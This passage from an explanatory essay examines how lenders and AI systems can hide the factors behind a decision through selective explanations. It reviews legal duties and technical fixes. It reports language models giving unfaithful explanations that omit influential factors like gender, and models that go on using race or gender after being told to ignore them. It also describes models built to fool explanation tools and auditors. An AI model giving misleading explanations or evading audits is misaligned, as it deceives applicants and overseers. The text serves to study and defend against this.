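Suppose the applicant herself asks for only the factors she can change, and the chatbot leaves out sex for that reason. The lender's conduct looks much more innocent, but Regulation B has no exception for an applicant's preferences. A complete letter would again satisfy it. The case is harder if the lender has told her only that she may ask for reasons, and then treats her question to the chatbot as that request. The lender could argue that she got what she asked for. She could answer that she never agreed to give up a reason she didn't know existed. Her argument seems stronger, but the regulation doesn't address this situation.

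A loan applicant's request matters more under the GDPR, because the right of access depends on what a person asks for. A lender that answers a clearly narrow question narrowly has probably not denied her that right, and she can ask for the full explanation later. But the GDPR also requires companies to provide meaningful information about automated decisions without waiting for a request, so the lender can't use her narrow question as a reason not to disclose that its model uses sex. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also gives her a right to an explanation, and a narrow answer to a narrow question probably doesn't deny her that right either.

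If she had applied for a job and asked only which skills to improve, a true answer about her skills would be weak evidence of pretext. She could still sue over the rejection, but she would need to learn from another source that her sex had counted against her.

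## Can people keep the choice without hiding causes?

The law doesn't settle whether an explanation that answers only a narrow question is enough. Designers can avoid part of this problem by building systems in which leaving a factor out of an explanation doesn't hide its effect. The most direct way is to remove the factor from the decision as well.

### Deciding again without the missing factor

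Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, distinguish incomplete explanations, which omit a factor that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite a factor that had no influence. Their method targets incomplete explanations, and it changes the answer to fit the explanation:

1. A second language model lists the separate pieces of information in the question.
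2. The first model answers and explains its answer. The second model notes which pieces the explanation gives as reasons.
3. The second model deletes all the other pieces from the question.
4. The first model answers the shortened question in a new session. The user receives this answer and its explanation.

In the nursing example from an earlier section, GPT-3.5 favoured women without ever citing gender. The method would delete both candidates' genders and ask the model again.

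The researchers tested it on 100 BBQ questions about social bias and on factual multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, such as a remark that the user likes one of the options. The table shows versions of Matton and colleagues' faithfulness score, which is close to 1 when explanations mostly cite the factors that matter most. For comparison, the researchers also just told the models to ignore the hint or, on BBQ, to cite exactly the factors that influenced them.

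| | No change | Instruction only | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Hints, Gemma-4-12B | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| BBQ, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| BBQ, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| BBQ, Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

The gains on hints are large, but the test was easy because the researchers used only questions where the hint had changed the model's answer, and a planted hint is easy to find and delete. On BBQ, the intervals overlap for all three models. Removal did cut the number of influential but rarely cited factors from 12 to 6 for the larger Qwen model and from 19 to 10 for Gemma, but the number rose from 15 to 16 for the smaller Qwen model. The smaller model gave the least consistent reasons for the same question, so the software deleted different things on each run and the answers varied. Combining removal with a method that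 splits each question into parts and answers them in separate sessions brought that model's number down to 6.

Luo and colleagues didn't test steered explanations, but with the method, leaving a factor out of the explanation would also remove it from the decision. Suppose a loan officer at the imaginary bank asks for an explanation without the postcode. The software would delete the postcode and decide again. Without her 15-point postcode penalty, the applicant would get the loan, so the bank could no longer hide the penalty while still applying it.

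The same rule would be a bad idea for factors that ought to count. If an applicant asked for changeable factors only, the rule would delete her past bankruptcies, and the bank might then approve a loan she can't repay. The provider would have to limit the method to factors that shouldn't affect the decision. The method also wouldn't tell her why the bank refused her the first time. And the study doesn't report whether the new answers were more accurate, which a lender would want to know.

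### Telling a model to ignore a factor

Telling the model to disregard the postcode is unreliable, although it takes less work than changing the file. Christian and Mazor (2026) show why in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 yes-or-no decisions about loans, promotions and similar matters. Each decision came in eight versions that varied the person's race and gender, and one version that mentioned neither.

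The researchers measured the distance between each answer and the model's answer to the blind version, using log-odds, a scale of how strongly the model leans towards yes. For GPT-4.1, the average distance was 3.85. It rose to 4.64 when they told the model to ignore race and gender, and to 9.24 when they asked it to estimate what it would have decided without knowing them. These instructions reduced the average differences between groups but made individual decisions less like blind ones. When the researchers showed the model a redacted copy after the original, the distance was still 7.25.

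A fresh copy of the model that never sees the details doesn't have to ignore them, which is why Luo and colleagues use a new session. But someone still has to redact the file properly. When Christian and Mazor let GPT-4.1 write to a copy of itself, 18% to 33% of its messages still revealed the person's gender through a pronoun, depending on the instruction.

Training can make models better at following instructions to ignore a factor. Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2024) introduced Focus Instruction Tuning in *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*. They trained three open models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on questions that came with instructions to focus on one feature or ignore another, and the target answer depended on the instruction. For a question from the BBQ bias benchmark, a model had to give the answer that the text supported if told to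 ignore gender, and the stereotyped answer if told to focus on it.

The researchers trained the models on six kinds of social characteristic and tested them on three more. The models followed the instructions about equally well for both sets. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and scores on a general knowledge test changed by at most 0.8 percentage points.

This method requires access to the model's weights and training questions with labelled features. It also measures how often the model gives the intended answer, which doesn't prove that gender had no influence on a borderline case. A bank would have to give the instruction when the model makes the decision, since giving it only for the explanation would produce another omission. The trained model will also follow stereotypes on request. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse the method to bias a model,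 but note that ordinary fine-tuning already allows this.

### When the deleted factor leaves traces

Deleting a factor doesn't help much if the rest of the file contains the same information. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the examples of a name on a résumé, which can reveal gender by itself, and a browsing history, which can reveal it through a combination of clues. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* found that the entries "husband" and "wife" in the Adult census records reveal a person's sex, so deleting the column for sex would hide very little. A language model can also pick up on how an applicant writes. The paper cites Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models assign worse outcomes to speakers of African American English based on dialect alone.

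The removal method has the same weakness, and Luo and colleagues recognise that it wrongly treats pieces of information as independent.

*Now You See Me Now You Don't*, whose author works at the lender Upstart, proposes a test for finding proxies. It flags a feature if, for any of its values, the share of people who belong to the protected group reaches

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of the people in the data, and B is how many times more common the value must be inside the group than outside it. Suppose a fifth of the bank's applicants are black. With B = 19, the test flags postcode only if at least 83% of the applicants from some postcode are black. With B = 3, the threshold falls to 43%. The lender chooses B, so it could set B high enough for postcode to pass the test even in a segregated city.

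Removing proxies also makes predictions less accurate. In Californian census data, deleting education reduced a model's score for predicting income from 0.896 to 0.887, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper proposes adjusting the feature's values instead, so that they reveal less about group membership. In one set of experiments, this kept 51% to 89% of what education had added to the score. But both the test and the adjustment handle one feature at a time, so a combination of harmless-looking features can still act as a proxy.

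### Saying that something is missing

A provider can also leave the decision unchanged, honour the request and add a sentence: "I've left out your postcode, as you asked, but it affected the decision." To decide when to add this, the system should change the factor and rerun the decision, like the auditor in the earlier sections, rather than rely on the chatbot's account.

Every short explanation omits something, so a system that reported every omission would add the same notice to every letter, and people would soon stop reading it. The system could instead report an omitted factor only if that factor would have reversed the decision by itself. For the bank's applicant, only her postcode and credit use meet that test. With an average loan size she would still have scored −5, and with an average income −6. An explanation that cites her credit use would need only one notice, about her postcode.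 This rule misses a factor that hurt her without deciding the outcome, so the bank should probably report protected attributes and known proxies even when their effect is smaller.

Privacy is harder to protect. Suppose an applicant asks the chatbot to leave out her health because she has to show the explanation to her landlord. A notice that her health affected the decision would reveal what she wanted to keep private. "Another factor affected the decision" is a bit better, but the landlord could still ask what the factor was. The bank could send the notice to her separately. If a loan officer asks for the omission, the applicant should still get the notice, because the officer's own privacy isn't at stake. Notices also create a risk for the bank, since someone could learn which factors matter by asking the chatbot to leave them out one at a time and seeing when a notice appears.

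Nobody seems to have tested whether such notices help the people who receive them. The closest evidence is from the 350-person lending experiment by Goyal and colleagues, which used disclosures much more detailed than a single sentence. Participants learned that the model predicted on-time repayment for 60% of men and 40% of women, and that this failed a common fairness test. Some also saw how strongly each college was associated with women.

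When participants saw colleges instead of gender, the full disclosure helped them recognise the bias, but their own decisions became significantly fairer only if they also had charts of the model's reasons. A vague notice would therefore probably achieve little. The applicant could still have the short explanation she asked for, but the notice should at least let her open a fuller account that identifies the factor and explains how much it counted and what it may be a proxy for.

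### Fixing the rules in advance

A notice doesn't stop a provider from running ten explanation programs and sending the most convenient result. Auditors can rarely prove this afterwards, so Hinns and colleagues recommend limiting the provider's choices beforehand:

- Software developers should let users control every random seed and remove hidden sources of randomness.
- Providers should disclose the method, the ranking rule, all the settings and seeds, and the computing budget. They should state the budget in search steps, because the same time limit allows a longer search on a faster computer.
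- Auditors should rerun the stated procedure and check how much the results change with other seeds and settings.
- Regulators should agree on standards for each sector, covering the ranking rule, the types of model and which features an explanation may change.

If a method needs randomness, a policy should fix the random seeds in advance or combine the results from several of them. The ranking rule should also produce few ties, since otherwise an arbitrary tie-break decides what the applicant is told.

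If the lender in the earlier cherry-picking example had committed to changing as few features as possible, it couldn't have switched to a distance rule to avoid mentioning gender. But it could have committed from the start to a rule that never changes gender, and then followed that rule in every letter, so a sector-wide standard matters more than a promise by one lender. Even with a standard, an auditor can't rule out that the lender tried other procedures without disclosing them.

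A fixed rule can still leave room for the applicant's preferences. The provider could produce and store the standard explanation before applying her request. She would get the version she wanted and could ask for the standard one at any time. An auditor could compare the two to see what the request removed. Hinns and colleagues don't propose this, but it follows naturally from their advice.

### Proving that the procedure ran

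Applicants can't rerun a secret model to check that the bank kept its promise. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a cryptographic solution. The bank first publishes a commitment to its model, which keeps the model secret and prevents the bank from changing it later. It also publishes its LIME settings or a commitment to them. With each decision, it sends a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that it ran the stated procedure on the committed model.

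The bank also can't rerun LIME with different seeds until the postcode drops down the list. The seed for LIME's artificial people combines two random numbers, one that the bank committed to earlier and one that the customer sends with her query, so neither side can control it.

For standard LIME on a neural network, the proof took up to about 90 seconds to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. But LIME used 300 artificial people instead of its usual 5,000, and the networks had only two layers of 16 units, so these times don't carry over to a large language model.

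The proof shows that the procedure ran correctly, not that the explanation is faithful. A bank could commit to the two-part model from *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, which treats artificial people fairly and real ones unfairly, and all its proofs would be valid. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prevent this attack and suggest that the bank would also have to prove how it trained the model. The settings can also hide a cause. If the bank commits to listing three features, the proof is valid even when a postcode ranked fourth is left out. And if a chatbot rewrites the list for the applicant, the proof covers only the original list.

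### Using a model that people can read

All of these designs except removal try to control an explanation added to a model afterwards. In a 2019 paper that Hinns and colleagues cite, Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead. A surrogate or a LIME score only approximates the model, and a provider can exploit any gap between the explanation and the model. A scorecard that adds up points has no such gap, so anyone who has the card can work out the decision, see the complete reason for it and notice if a letter leaves out the postcode.

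The usual objection to simple models is that complex ones predict better. A bank that gives up a complex model may refuse more people who would repay and lend to more who won't, which harms customers as well as the bank. Rudin replies that simple models often do about as well on tables of meaningful features if someone prepares the data carefully. This is plausible for ordinary loans, and a bank can measure the difference on its own data. The reply is much weaker for images and free text, which have no obvious list of features to give points to.

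A readable model protects people only if they are allowed to see it. The model in Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment was readable, but that didn't help the participants who saw only a misleading description of it. The bank would have to show each applicant at least her own points, which would reveal some trade secrets and make the system easier to game.

### Which design stops which kind of concealment

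A bank that makes decisions from a table of data could probably prevent most concealment by using a readable model, storing a standard explanation, and showing a notice whenever a request removes something important from the explanation. If a language model makes the decision, it is better to start by removing improper factors beforehand and having auditors choose which factors to test without relying on the model's explanations.

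| Type of concealment | Design that stops it | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks for an explanation without a factor that changed the decision | A notice, based on a test of the decision | The notice is too vague, or the wrong person reads it |
| A language model doesn't mention an improper influence | Removing uncited factors and deciding again | Other details reveal the factor, or the new explanation cites false reasons |
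| A model keeps using a factor after an instruction to ignore it | A fresh copy that never sees the factor; Focus Instruction Tuning makes this less likely | Poor redaction, or features that the training didn't prepare it for |
| The provider picks a convenient explanation, setting or seed | Rules fixed in advance, with ExpProof to enforce them for LIME | The rule itself excludes the factor |
| The provider explains a different model from the one it uses | ExpProof, or a readable model that applicants can check | The model is too large for the proof, or nobody checks |
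| The provider builds a model that fools explanation programs | A readable model | The provider doesn't let anyone read it |
| A permitted feature stands in for a protected one | A proxy test, followed by removing or adjusting the feature | Several features together act as the proxy |
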